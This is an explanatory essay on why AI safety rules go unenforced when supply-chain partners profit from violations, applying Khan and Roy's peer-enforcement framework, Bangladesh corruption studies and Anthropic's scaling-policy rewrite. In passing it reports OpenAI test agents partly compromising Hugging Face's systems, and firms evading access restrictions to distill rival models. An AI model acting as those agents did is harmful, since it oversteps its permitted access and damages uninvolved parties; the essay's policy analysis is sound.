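# Enforcing AI safety rules when the whole industry profits from breaking them

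## Enforcement from above and enforcement by peers

An AI safety rule is any requirement meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some are laws, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards and codes of practice, which the industry helps to write, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Other rules are terms in a contract between two companies, or public promises by a company. Leading developers made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and joined another voluntary accord in September 2026. The 2023 commitments have no legal force, and *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) adds that no independent body enforces them.

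Following a safety rule usually costs money. A developer that holds back a model for another month of testing loses sales to a rival that does not. The company that rents computers to the developer earns less that month, the developer's business customers wait, and its investors see a lower return. A rule can therefore have wide public support even though nobody in the industry gains by making others follow it.

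Economists who study institutions have seen this problem in other settings. Mushtaq Khan and Pallavi Roy, of SOAS University of London, work on corruption in developing countries, where laws are often good but many people break them. In their explanation, whether people follow a rule depends on who, apart from the state, has a reason to object when somebody breaks it. They did not write about AI companies, so applying their explanation to AI is an inference, and parts of it may not fit.

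### The principal–agent model

Economists commonly model enforcement as a relationship between a *principal*, who wants some outcome, and an *agent*, who has to deliver it. A contract or law sets out what the agent must do, how the principal will monitor the work and what penalty follows a breach. The principal might be a government agency and the agent a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. The rule might require the developer to test each new model for dangerous abilities and report the results before release. The developer knows much more than the agency about how the tests went, so it can leave out a bad result or test half-heartedly. Principals also have principals of their own. *Making anti-corruption real* (Khan and Roy, 2022) gives the example of a health ministry that supervises hospitals and answers to politicians and, through them, to voters.

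An agent that cares only about money will break the rule when the gain exceeds the penalty it can expect. That expected penalty is a product of three things:

expected penalty = (chance that the principal finds out) × (chance that the principal then acts) × (size of the penalty)

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a test, the fine is $1 billion, and the agency has an even chance of finding out. If the agency acts on nine in ten of the violations it finds, the expected penalty is $450 million, far more than the gain. If it acts on one in twenty, the expected penalty is $25 million. Even doubling the fine and making detection certain would then raise the expected penalty only to $100 million, which equals the gain.

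Standard anti-corruption programmes focus mostly on detection and penalties. Transparency reforms (investigative journalism, better records, digital systems) help the principal detect corruption. Accountability reforms add harsher punishments and better courts and procedures for imposing them. Khan and Roy object that a better procedure does not give the principal a reason to use it or the strength to see it through.

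The principal may share in the profits of the violation. An official who takes a cut of an overpriced contract will not cancel it, and voters who live off a politician's patronage may re-elect him knowing what he does. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Mushtaq Khan on using institutional economics to predict effective government reforms*, Khan says that in a developing country the taxi driver from the airport will point out which building belongs to which minister. More information changes little when people already know about the corruption. The principal may also be weaker than the agent, and find no allies when the agent resists. Strengthening the enforcement agency can make things worse if the ruling party then uses it to lock up the opposition.

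Even without bribery, a government that buys AI systems has a stake in getting them soon and cheaply, whatever its regulators think. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which draws on public documents, places US federal agencies and the US military among the buyers furthest down the chain. Being a buyer does not make the government a colluding principal, since a buyer may also want a safe product, but the usual assumption that the enforcer is disinterested needs checking case by case.

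### Queues and horizontal checks

Principals who ignore violations are common in some countries and rare in others. Khan and Roy attribute this to differences in the pressure other organisations apply, rather than to the character of officials. Where the rule of law is strong, other organisations challenge a regulator who ignores a violation, and a powerful company caught breaking the law struggles to find allies to protect it. The contract between principal and agent seems self-sufficient only because many other parties put pressure on both.

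Khan and Roy use *vertical* for the relationship between principal and agent, and *horizontal* for every other relationship that either party has. The parties to a horizontal relationship need not be equal in rank, and the relationship can be a contract with its own monitoring and penalties or plain buying and selling. Vertical enforcement, then, is enforcement by someone with formal authority over the rule-breaker. A horizontal check is a penalty that a peer, trading partner or neighbour imposes on the rule-breaker out of self-interest, such as refusing to do business with them, warning others, or pressing the official enforcer to act.

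Their everyday example is a queue. Khan says in the interview that in London, the other people in line send a queue-jumper to the back, and the police are rarely involved. The police still matter a little, because they would step in if someone used force. But Khan and Roy observe that with the same police and the same culture, a queue can hold inside a bank in the capital, where the customers have comparable power, and collapse in a poor district, where most people depend on a powerful few and nobody dares to object. An officer who intervenes there may get a reprimand back at the station for upsetting an important local.

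Khan told 80,000 Hours that vertical enforcement, or enforcement from above, works only if "99% — or at least 90%" of enforcement is already happening without it. He gave this estimate in conversation and cited no measurement for it, and it is not obvious what one would count. Elsewhere in the interview, he says enforcement from above starts to work once the genuine cheats are down to a manageable share, "like 10% or so". That figure describes how many violators there are, not who catches them. The safest reading is that peers must do most of the enforcement.

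A formal model supports that weaker claim. In Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, each person or firm chooses how to behave, and chance then pairs it with a partner. The law sets a ceiling on behaviour. The government sees what goes on inside any given pair with some probability η; when it sees nothing, a violator pays a fine only if the partner reports it. A law-abiding partner wants to report, because a mismatch in behaviour is costly to both sides and the report forces the violator back down to the legal limit. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since inspectors who came to look would see both of them. If a share *s* of the population obeys the law, a violator's chance of punishment is therefore

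η + (1 − η) × *s*

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the government alone catches 5% of violations. Where 90% of people obey the law, a violator faces a 90.5% chance of punishment, and partners' reports account for about 94% of the cases. The chance falls to 14.5% where only 10% obey, even though the government is equally vigilant and the fine is the same. Each extra violator also removes a potential witness, so law-breaking leads to more law-breaking, and the same law can result in either high or low compliance. Acemoglu and Jackson find that abruptly tightening a law that conflicts with common practice can backfire for this reason, while gradual tightening can shift common practice toward compliance.

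Acemoglu and Jackson open with the ban on duelling that Louis XIII imposed in France in 1626. He and his successor, Louis XIV, even executed officers who took part, yet one historian counted 10,000 duels and more than 4,000 deaths in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities did not see most duels and depended on reports from participants and witnesses, who came from the same circles and followed the same code. Acemoglu and Jackson add that peer reporting is weaker wherever violators deal mainly with other violators. Assuming random pairing therefore overstates how well peer reporting would work in an industry where a few large companies keep doing business with each other.

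Peers cannot replace the state. In this model a partner's report works only because a government receives it and imposes the fine. Khan also says that enforcement from above should continue, to keep pressure on the system, though he objects to expecting it to be enough. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four settings for governing models in use and rates voluntary industry self-regulation the weakest. Enforcement in that setting rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Some of the technical safeguards the paper considers need a trusted outside party to verify them, which this setting, as the paper defines it, lacks.

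### Power, capability and interest

A peer must have three things before it can check anyone, and Khan and Roy use ordinary words for them in particular senses.

*Power* here means holding power, which is how long a party can hold out in a conflict while absorbing losses and inflicting them on the other side. Money, good organisation and the ability to rally supporters around a cause all increase it. Only relative power matters. In some of Khan and Roy's field studies, the effective monitors were villagers who were poor by any national standard but about as powerful as the building contractors they were watching.

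*Capability* refers to how an organisation makes its living. An organisation with productive capability creates something that others value, whether they pay for it in a market or through taxes. The more complex its work, the more it depends on contracts with strangers, and the more it needs those strangers to keep to the rules. A small firm that survives only by breaking the rules will not report a supplier for doing the same. Other organisations are well run but live by extraction, with the mafia as the extreme case. They may enforce strict rules on their own members while forcing outsiders to break the law.

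*Interest* means that the party gains from enforcement, given what everyone around it can do. It does not follow from the other two. *A New Approach to Anti-Corruption* (Roy, Khan and Slota 2022), a guide for practitioners, describes a monopoly that is powerful and highly capable but does not care whether anyone enforces the rules, because its position is already comfortable. Khan and Roy expect an interest in enforcement to appear when a sector has many productive organisations of similar strength, each unwilling to let a competitor enjoy a special advantage. Checking also requires people to keep gathering information, passing it on and turning down profitable deals. Public anger can bring down a government, but few people keep watching the next one unless they have a material stake.

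The framework has been tested least here. Shutt (2025), reviewing it for the SOAS research programme that produced it, notes that nobody has yet extended it to political corruption, where fewer parties have the power or interest to press for enforcement and doing so is riskier. An industry with a handful of very large firms may resemble political corruption more than it resembles a village road project.

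### The parties in the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain begins with the companies that design and make chips, such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing power for training and running models. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models. Deployers, which can be businesses or public bodies, build a model into their own product or work, and users then use it. Bystanders, whom Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call recipients in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, experience what an AI system does without having had any part in producing it. Investors finance the chain at several points. Many firms hold more than one position. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing power and sells finished products. Cen and colleagues' map covers about 4,500 organisations,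 and the best connected are Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Among companies, the top tenth account for roughly 80% of the recorded relationships, measured by number of ties rather than revenue.

Which of these parties would enforce a safety rule on another, and when?

Companies in the AI industry may not enforce safety rules on each other, even though they are some of the most productive organisations in the world and most of the largest are in countries with a working rule of law. Khan and Roy compare horizontal checks in such countries to gravity, always there and easy to forget, but they also say that productive organisations may at first defend only the particular rules that their own business needs. A cloud provider needs its customers to pay their bills, but it may not need them to test their models for dangerous abilities.

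Everyone in a queue can see somebody push in, but a skipped safety test leaves nothing for a customer to notice, which makes the rule harder to enforce. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is split between developers and users. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the models fail.

Large business customers can influence the companies that supply their models and computing, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), but smaller firms that have built their product around one supplier's tools may find it hard to leave. Some of the parties best placed to apply pressure also have a financial stake in the developer's success. Cen and colleagues found documents recording an investment tie between Microsoft and OpenAI in each of the 48 months they covered. Microsoft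 also supplies OpenAI with computing power and sells products built on OpenAI's models.

Parties who all want fewer accidents can still have different interests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells to several competing businesses, and assumes that the businesses bear the cost when the AI system misbehaves. The businesses then have a reason to pay for safety, but the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value its spending creates. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to a customer, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

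AI developers may have the most to lose from their rivals' carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's accident could devastate the whole industry, which ought to give developers a reason to watch each other. It argues that they will still take too little care, because a developer that cuts corners keeps the savings while its competitors bear most of the harm.

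## How to test whether anyone will enforce a rule

Most companies in the AI supply chain have reasons both to object to a skipped safety test and to keep quiet about it, so we can't tell from their incentives alone which of them would act. Khan and Roy look for places where peers are already acting. They start from a puzzle in their field research, where the same official, applying the same rule, gets honest work from one contractor and fraud from another.

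### The procedure

Roy and colleagues begin with background work. The investigator lists the parties with a stake in a sector and assesses the power, capability and interest of each, using its income and privileges, including unofficial ones, as a first guide to its power. This map helps in choosing a sector where less rule-breaking would do people some good. The closer investigation then has four steps:

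1. Find parties who face the same rule, the same official enforcer and the same penalties, but who break the rule to different degrees.
2. Compare the customers, rivals and neighbours of the parties who comply with those of the parties who don't.
3. Ask why some of those peers object to violations. What do they gain, and what can they do to a violator?
4. Choose a strategy that fits the answer, and test the explanation behind it before relying on it.

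Step 1 matters most. If two contractors answer to the same agency and face the same penalties, neither the agency nor the penalties can explain why only one of them steals. Khan and Roy look first for the explanation in the people and firms each contractor deals with.

In step 4, the investigator chooses among three strategies, and Khan and Roy try the easiest first. Where some peers already penalize violators, the first strategy is to get more peers to do the same. Where nearly everyone breaks the rule, the investigator finds no contrast in step 1 and asks why each party breaks it. Some may be *reluctant violators*, who break the rule because following it is currently impossible or ruinous. Others are *free-riders*, who could follow the rule but do better by breaking it. The second strategy is to make compliance feasible for the reluctant violators, in the hope that they will start putting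 pressure on the free-riders. Sometimes neither strategy will work, as with oil theft in the Niger Delta, where too many livelihoods depend on the stolen oil. There, Khan and Roy advise reducing the harm directly and, over years, building other ways for people to earn a living.

Anyone applying step 1 to AI will have only a few frontier developers to compare, and these differ in much besides their customers and investors. Deployers look more promising, since many of them build on the same few models. An investigator could ask which deployers follow a developer's usage rules, and whether they have different customers or insurers from the deployers that don't.

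### Neighbours of a building site

Bangladesh builds river embankments and cyclone shelters to protect its low-lying coast, and contractors and officials steal much of the money. *Win-win* (Khan, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) estimates from 38 projects that 35% of the funds disappear on average. It then compares a pair of shelters and a pair of embankments. Within each pair, the same agency ran both projects with money from the same fund, and the costs and formal oversight were similar. Earlier work by Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption organisation, suggested that one project in each pair was less corrupt than the other.

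To measure corruption, interviewers asked 31 insiders, including officials, contractors and journalists, about six kinds of it, such as poor materials and collusion between the contractor and the agency. If even one person who had looked into the matter said yes, the researchers recorded the answer as yes. To measure monitoring, they asked 1,901 nearby households whether any member had been involved in carrying out the project.

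| Project | Kinds of corruption, out of six | Households involved | Better-off households involved | Households in the district reporting corruption in public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone shelter, Barguna | 1 | 36.7% | 53.9% | 96% |
| Cyclone shelter, Barishal | 3 | 19.4% | 23.1% | 73% |
| Embankment, Barishal | 2 | 25.8% | 36.9% | 73% |
| Embankment, Satkhira | 6 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 34% |

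The peers here were farmers and business owners with above-average incomes for the area. SOAS-ACE's *Case Study*, from the research consortium that Khan and Roy lead, describes them as small landholders and petty traders. They stood to gain because, in everyday use, an embankment can carry a road and a shelter can house a school or community centre. A farmer with a surplus to sell wants a road that holds up. People with high wages were no more likely than others to get involved, and the landless benefited mainly from construction jobs, which do not depend on the quality of the cement.

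None of the households listed any formal anti-corruption activity. They spoke of offering support, settling disputes, or telling the authorities when work was going badly. Khan and colleagues think the real pressure is informal. A landowner might chat with the contractor in a tea shop, for example, and hint at the powerful people he could call on. They also see an ethical advantage in relying on people like this landowner, who can judge the risk for themselves. Outside campaigners may persuade poorer villagers to take on a contractor and then leave them without protection.

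The household survey is large, but the sample for testing the link between monitoring and corruption is only four projects. If the two were unrelated, both pairs of projects would still line up this way about one time in four.

The last column of the table addresses one rival explanation, that honest districts have both honest builders and confident citizens. In each pair, the cleaner project was in the more corrupt district. Khan and Roy later described this as a deliberate choice of sites, but the original paper describes it as a check on a possible problem. If it was only a check, the pattern might be due to luck.

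Reverse causation is harder to rule out. The survey took place several years after construction, and people living near a badly built embankment get little benefit from it. In Satkhira, only 7% of households reported better protection from disasters, and 0.5% reported any benefit to farming or fishing. Corruption may have caused these low benefits, rather than low benefits keeping monitors away.

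The shelters are a better test. The more corrupt one helped ordinary people somewhat: 35% of households near it reported shorter journeys, compared with 20% near the cleaner one. But only 5% reported gains in farming or fishing, compared with 44% near the cleaner one, and only 5% reported gains in trade, compared with 24%. So the project that did less for farmers and traders attracted fewer of them as monitors, as Khan and colleagues predicted.

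### Rival bidders for power contracts

Private companies generate more than 40% of Bangladesh's electricity and sell it to a public distributor. Khan and Roy estimate that overpriced contracts cost around $1 billion a year. The consortium compared 58 private plants over eight years and found a 25% gap in the prices they charged, after adjusting for fuel, plant size and year of construction. Roy and colleagues call this technique matching. It compares each case with those most similar to it on everything the researchers can measure.

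The cheaper projects could borrow from development finance institutions, which lend to projects in poorer countries. The loans had below-market interest rates and were not reserved for any particular investor. Investors without political connections normally stay out of this market because the risk of not getting paid is too high. The loans lowered that risk, so these investors bid too. Well-connected companies still won sometimes, but they had to bid much lower.

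The peers doing the checking were these outside bidders, and what they stood to gain was the contract. They didn't have to expose anybody.

Cheap loans may explain part of the price gap. They lower the cost of a power plant, so the price might have fallen even with a single bidder, and Khan and Roy do not say that the researchers adjusted for the cost of borrowing. Khan and Roy do say that the loans were available for fortuitous reasons, which makes it less likely that lenders simply picked the honest projects.

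This kind of check doesn't work well for AI safety. Collusion raises electricity prices, so an honest rival can win business, but skipping a safety test makes a model cheaper and lets the developer release it sooner, so competition on price and speed rewards the violator. A rival bidder would help only if the buyer insists on proof of testing and can tell good proof from bad.

### Factories that hire trainees

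Khan, Kabir and Ajefu (2019) studied private companies that train workers with public money. Programmes commonly pay these trainers in stages, when a trainee enrols, graduates and finds work. In Bangladesh the last payment is usually a third of the total, according to SOAS-ACE's *Reducing incentives for fraud and corruption in skills programmes in Bangladesh* (2019). This payment is meant to reward training that leads to jobs, but it also rewards trainers for reporting fake ones.

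The researchers studied 12 trainers who prepared people for the garment industry. All 12 had similar courses and staff, and answered to the same agency under the same reporting rules. The researchers compared the jobs each trainer had claimed with follow-up checks and found that over-reporting ranged from 0% to 60%.

The difference lay in the factories each trainer supplied. The researchers combined several measures of factory productivity into one index and found more fraud where the factories scored low. In a well-run factory, a trained worker raises output straight away, so the factory hires trained people and soon notices the badly trained ones. In a poorly run factory, the production line is slow whoever works on it, so the manager does better to hire cheap, untrained workers at the gate. The peers here are the well-run factories, and their gain is higher output.

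Calling all of this checking is a stretch. A factory that turns away a bad trainee does cost the trainer a fee. But a trainer whose graduates get jobs also has nothing to lie about, even if the factory has never heard of the fraud. A trainer stuck with factories that don't want its graduates looks more like a reluctant violator. The two explanations call for different remedies, because inspecting that trainer more strictly would not create jobs.

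In later work from the same consortium, however, Khan, Kabir and van Huellen (2025, *Skills Training, Corruption and Organisational Capabilities*) found more fraud at both ends of the scale. The very best factories also have little use for graduates of an average trainer, so trainers who supply them exaggerate too. A powerful, highly productive peer therefore will not always help enforce a rule, because it may not need what the rule protects. A dozen trainers is also a small sample for judging whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve.

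Swisscontact's *Lessons Learned* reaches different conclusions about Sudokkho, the training programme that supplied the data. It blames poor equipment and weak teaching at the training companies, and above all bad timing, because trainees graduated when the factories were not recruiting. Many trainers also lacked the contacts or systems to find anyone a real job. If timing was the main problem, changing the training calendar might cut fraud more cheaply than a campaign to modernise factories.

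Sudokkho stopped paying trainers for job placements and set up monitoring that took a lot of staff and money, rather than waiting for peers to solve the problem. SOAS-ACE had judged standard monitoring and audits insufficient to control this fraud. Swisscontact gives no fraud rates from before and after the change, so the disagreement is unresolved. Even so, anyone designing an AI rule should check, before recruiting enforcers, whether the rule itself rewards people for lying.

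### Doctors who do not turn up

In rural Bangladesh, between 30% and 50% of health workers may be absent at any time. The government installed fingerprint readers and published the attendance records online. The records confirmed that absence was widespread, but very little happened as a result, because no manager can discipline half the staff.

With nearly everyone breaking the rule, there was no honest group to compare with a dishonest one. The consortium asked junior doctors about their reasons, using a *discrete choice experiment*. In an experiment of this kind, people choose repeatedly between imaginary options, here jobs with different conditions, and the researchers infer how much each condition matters to them. A statistical method then sorts people into groups with similar preferences. It found three:

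- doctors who already came to work;
- doctors who were often absent for reasons such as poor security for women or a lack of amenities for families;
- doctors who were unlikely to come whatever the conditions, many of them probably political appointees.

The middle group are the reluctant violators, and the last group are the free-riders. Simulations suggested that almost half of the doctors would attend if the government dealt with their complaints.

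Khan and Roy expect the doctors who come to work to put pressure on those who still don't. The doctors who come would presumably have less work if their colleagues came too. But this is a forecast, because the experiment measured what doctors say they would choose and did not observe any doctor checking another. A doctor who has started coming to work might prefer to avoid a quarrel with a colleague who has friends in the ruling party.

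The distinction between the groups is useful even if that forecast fails. Harsh enforcement against everyone unites the free-riders with people who would otherwise have supported the rule. When it partly succeeds, it tends to catch the weakest. In Khan and Roy's Nigerian example, small businesses buy black-market diesel or steal electricity because the national grid keeps failing, and prosecution might close them down. The consortium worked with 32 such businesses on plans for a shared local grid, whose users would have a reason to stop each other from stealing power or leaving bills unpaid.

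An AI rule can produce reluctant violators in the same way. Suppose a law requires every deployer to document how its model behaves under attack. A small company that rents the model can't do this unless the developer shares its test results. Fining the small company wouldn't help it comply. Requiring developers to share their results might bring hundreds of such companies into compliance and give them grounds to complain about any developer that refuses.

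Free-riders will claim that they break the rule reluctantly, and a company that has hired lobbyists will do so convincingly. Khan and Roy's surveys have the same problem, because a doctor can also exaggerate a grievance. Two checks seem sensible. One is to see whether similar companies manage to comply. The other is to remove the obstacle to compliance and see who keeps breaking the rule.

### Did the reforms work?

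Two of the four Bangladesh studies compared finished projects, one compared trainers within a running programme, and the doctors' study simulated a policy. None measured corruption before and after a reform that the researchers had recommended. The studies show where rule-breaking was lower and suggest why, but they don't show whether someone can produce the same effect on purpose, which is what matters most to a person designing enforcement.

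The embankment study illustrates the gap. It recommends a cheap and specific change, which is to give projects more everyday uses and have contractors offer the community several possible locations to choose from. Three years after the study came out, SOAS-ACE (2025) was still describing what this change *would* do. The consortium has since begun monitoring how some of its recommendations work in practice, according to SOAS-ACE's *Skills in Bangladesh*, which gives the example of a strategy against overpriced medicines.

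That strategy includes a peer with a reason to enforce the rule, the company selling the cheap version of a medicine. Roy and colleagues describe laboratory tests of whether expensive and cheap versions of the same medicine differ in quality. If the versions don't differ and the results are public, the company can use the results against a competitor that bribes doctors to prescribe the expensive one. We would learn more about the method from the results of a reform of this kind than from another comparison of past projects.

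Khan and Roy's matched comparisons are more rigorous than most evaluations in the field. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, reviewed evaluations of anti-corruption programmes and found that three quarters had no formal research design. Matched comparisons are good enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but too weak to justify cutting back official enforcement in the expectation that peers will take over.

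### Is it just a trap?

Political scientists Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell instead treat widespread corruption as a collective-action problem. People break the rules because they expect everyone else to, and they would gain little by being honest alone. As the number of violators rises, each one is less likely to be punished. Enforcers also get discouraged, because another violator will replace anyone they remove. Khan and Roy take this argument to mean that small reforms are bound to fail because people return to their old habits, and that only a "big bang" of many simultaneous reforms could bring a society to the point where honesty sustains itself.

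Acemoglu and Jackson's model, in which law-abiding partners report violators, helps show where the two sides disagree, though neither side uses it. Suppose, as before, that the government alone catches 5% of violations. Suppose also that the fine is twice the gain from cheating. Cheating then becomes unprofitable once the chance of punishment exceeds 50%.

A modest campaign that raises obedience from 10% to 20% lifts the chance of enforcement only from 14.5% to 24%, so cheating is still profitable and the gains are lost. A campaign that raises obedience to 60% lifts the chance to 62%, and the higher obedience lasts. The tipping point is about 47% obedience, which is the argument for a "big bang", a single push large enough to get past it.

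Khan and Roy's reply is that the better state may not exist. The calculation assumed that every law-abiding partner would report a violation. Let *k* be the share of them with the power and the interest to do so. With η again the government's own detection rate and *s* the share who obey, the chance of punishment becomes

η + (1 − η) × *k* × *s*

If only a third of honest partners would report cheating, the first person to cheat has about a 37% chance of being caught, even when everybody else obeys. Cheating is still worthwhile at that level of risk, so obedience breaks down however hard the initial push was. Khan and Roy accept that a big bang can work where enough organisations already have the strength and the interest to defend the rules. Elsewhere they expect disruption, followed by a return to the old arrangements or worse.

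Reluctant violators are also why small reforms can last. A doctor who stayed away because the clinic was unsafe will keep coming once it is safe, whatever other doctors do. Suppose 10% of people already obey and another 45% are reluctant violators. Making compliance feasible for them raises obedience to 55%, past the tipping point, without sweeping reform or more fines. This too works only if *k* is high enough.

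Khan and Roy give thin evidence against "big bang" anti-corruption drives. They write that many developing countries have tried radical drives and reverted within a few years, but they do not name the countries at that point in their report. They make an exception for countries that are nearly ready, which is hard to test because anyone can conclude after a drive succeeds that the country must have been nearly ready. To test this, someone would have to measure the power and interests of the organisations involved before the drive began.

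Both accounts could be right about different AI rules. Some developers may want to test for longer and fear only that their rivals won't. Requiring longer tests from every company by the same date would help them, but introducing the requirement company by company would not. After that date, though, a developer that quietly goes back to shorter tests gains an advantage over the rest. The requirement will last only if someone who can detect this also has a reason to act on it.

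## Who gains and who loses when an AI safety rule is broken

Suppose a frontier developer skips a test for dangerous abilities to release a model a month earlier. The table shows how this affects everyone else in the supply chain. The effects listed are inferred from each party's position, and researchers have measured few of them.

| Party | What it gains or loses | What it can observe | What cost it can impose |
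|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Lose sales now, and share the blame after an accident | The released model, but not the tests behind it | Bad publicity, complaints to regulators |
| Chip makers | Gain, because faster development sells more chips | Orders and deliveries | Delay or refuse deliveries |
| Cloud providers | Gain rent, and more if they own shares in the developer | How much computing the developer uses | Suspend service |
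| Investors | Gain from earlier sales, lose if an accident ruins the company | Internal papers if the stake is large, otherwise public reports | Withhold money, replace managers |
| Deployers | Gain a better model sooner, lose if it fails in their product | How the model behaves in their own work | Switch supplier, sue under the contract |
| Insurers | Lose if they must pay a claim | Whatever they require before selling cover | Raise the price, refuse cover |
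| Employees | Gain if they own shares, but face the same danger as everyone else | Test results and internal arguments | Refuse, resign, report |
| Governments | Gain economic and military advantage, lose if the public comes to harm | What the law makes companies report, and their own tests | Fines, bans, lost contracts |
| Bystanders | Bear the risk and get little of the profit | Almost nothing until harm occurs | Lawsuits, votes, protest |

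Employees see the most of what a developer does, but they depend on it for their income. Bystanders have the most to lose from a serious accident and see the least. The victim may have no part in the project, like Hugging Face, a company whose systems OpenAI's test agents partly compromised in 2026. Governments can fine a developer for dropping a safeguard or punish it for keeping one, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic sought limits on military uses of its model Claude.

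### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Cloud providers and chip makers seem well placed to enforce safety rules because no developer can work without them, but several own shares in the developers they supply. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and NVIDIA up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Google competes with it.

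*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic's computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 are worth up to $517 billion. Many run for years. If Anthropic paid the full amount in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $4.3 billion a month, whether or not it had a new model to sell. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), equal to about ten minutes of those payments.

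A delay would cost Anthropic less than these payments, because it could keep earning from its older models. Even so, a company with bills this large and its suppliers both have strong reasons to want its next model released on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the developers' funding will keep them from slowing down. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who similarly argued in 2024 that the investors and computing companies that pay for huge training runs will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns.

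A cloud provider that owns a large stake in an AI developer has more to lose from a ruinous accident than an ordinary supplier, and it may see documents that other suppliers don't. Microsoft can lose the whole value of its stake in OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would not normally have to pay for harm beyond that. Ownership therefore gives a cloud provider a reason to prevent accidents that would damage the developer, but much less reason to limit the harm those accidents do to others.

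Khan and Roy call corruption *networked* when so many connected parties profit from it that almost none would gain by stopping it. The ownership ties make this more likely in AI. But whether a violation is networked depends on the rule. For example, developers have put a lot of work into enforcing one that protects their sales.

### The rule against copying a rival's model

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Paganini (2026) notes in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the technique is legitimate and common. A competitor that distills an expensive model without permission gets some of its benefit at a fraction of the cost. Developers forbid this in their terms of service. In written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Mahmood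 said that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese companies of doing it anyway.

The developers found much of the evidence themselves. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

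The White House then took up the complaint, accusing China in April of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI technology, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists which American models each company went after and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

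This is close to what Khan and Roy would expect. The developer that loses sales also has the requests recorded on its own computers. It can close the accounts without anyone's permission, and it is powerful enough to get officials in Washington to listen. It also gets most of the benefit if the copying stops.

All six companies in this case are Chinese, and the US government has its own reasons to hold back Chinese AI, so we can't assume that American developers would get the same help against each other. It's also unclear whether the enforcement works, since the agencies were still describing the extraction in the present tense in September, seven months after the developers' disclosures.

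### Rules that protect other people

A rule requiring tests before release has almost none of these advantages. A skipped test leaves no record on the rival's computers. If the rival investigates and complains, and the developer then runs the test, most of the benefit goes to people who might have been harmed and to other developers who did nothing. The rival may also have skipped a test itself and so prefer to keep quiet, like the law-breaking partners in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

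Many rules fall between the two. A bank that uses a model to answer customers will notice when the model gives wrong answers, and it can move to another supplier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should therefore lead developers to spend considerable amounts on preventing many types of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. But it also argues that developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

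Security rules are another mixed case. A developer doesn't want anyone to steal its model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model, so it will pay for some protection without being told to. But a thief could use the model to attack other people, and the developer would suffer only part of that harm. It may therefore have its own reasons to follow a rule that requires defences against ordinary burglars, but not one that requires the much stronger defences needed against a foreign intelligence service.

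Anyone filling in the table for a real rule should therefore start with the loss, and ask who would be worse off next month if a developer broke the rule and whether they would know why. With distillation, another developer would be worse off, and it would know why from its own records. A skipped safety test may leave nobody worse off by then.

### Is Anthropic a reluctant violator?

If no developer will punish another for skipping a safety test, it matters a great deal whether developers are free-riders or reluctant violators, who would run the test if circumstances allowed.

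The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which in its first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

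Strictly speaking, Anthropic rewrote the rule before it had to choose whether to follow or break it. But the company explained why it did not expect to follow the rule, and we need to assess that explanation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain abilities. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic's announcement (2026) cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" for anyone.

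He also describes an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that its models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause, though he doesn't think the company gave in to it. Like the final payment to Bangladesh's job trainers, the old policy rewarded the people filling in the forms for giving the convenient answer.

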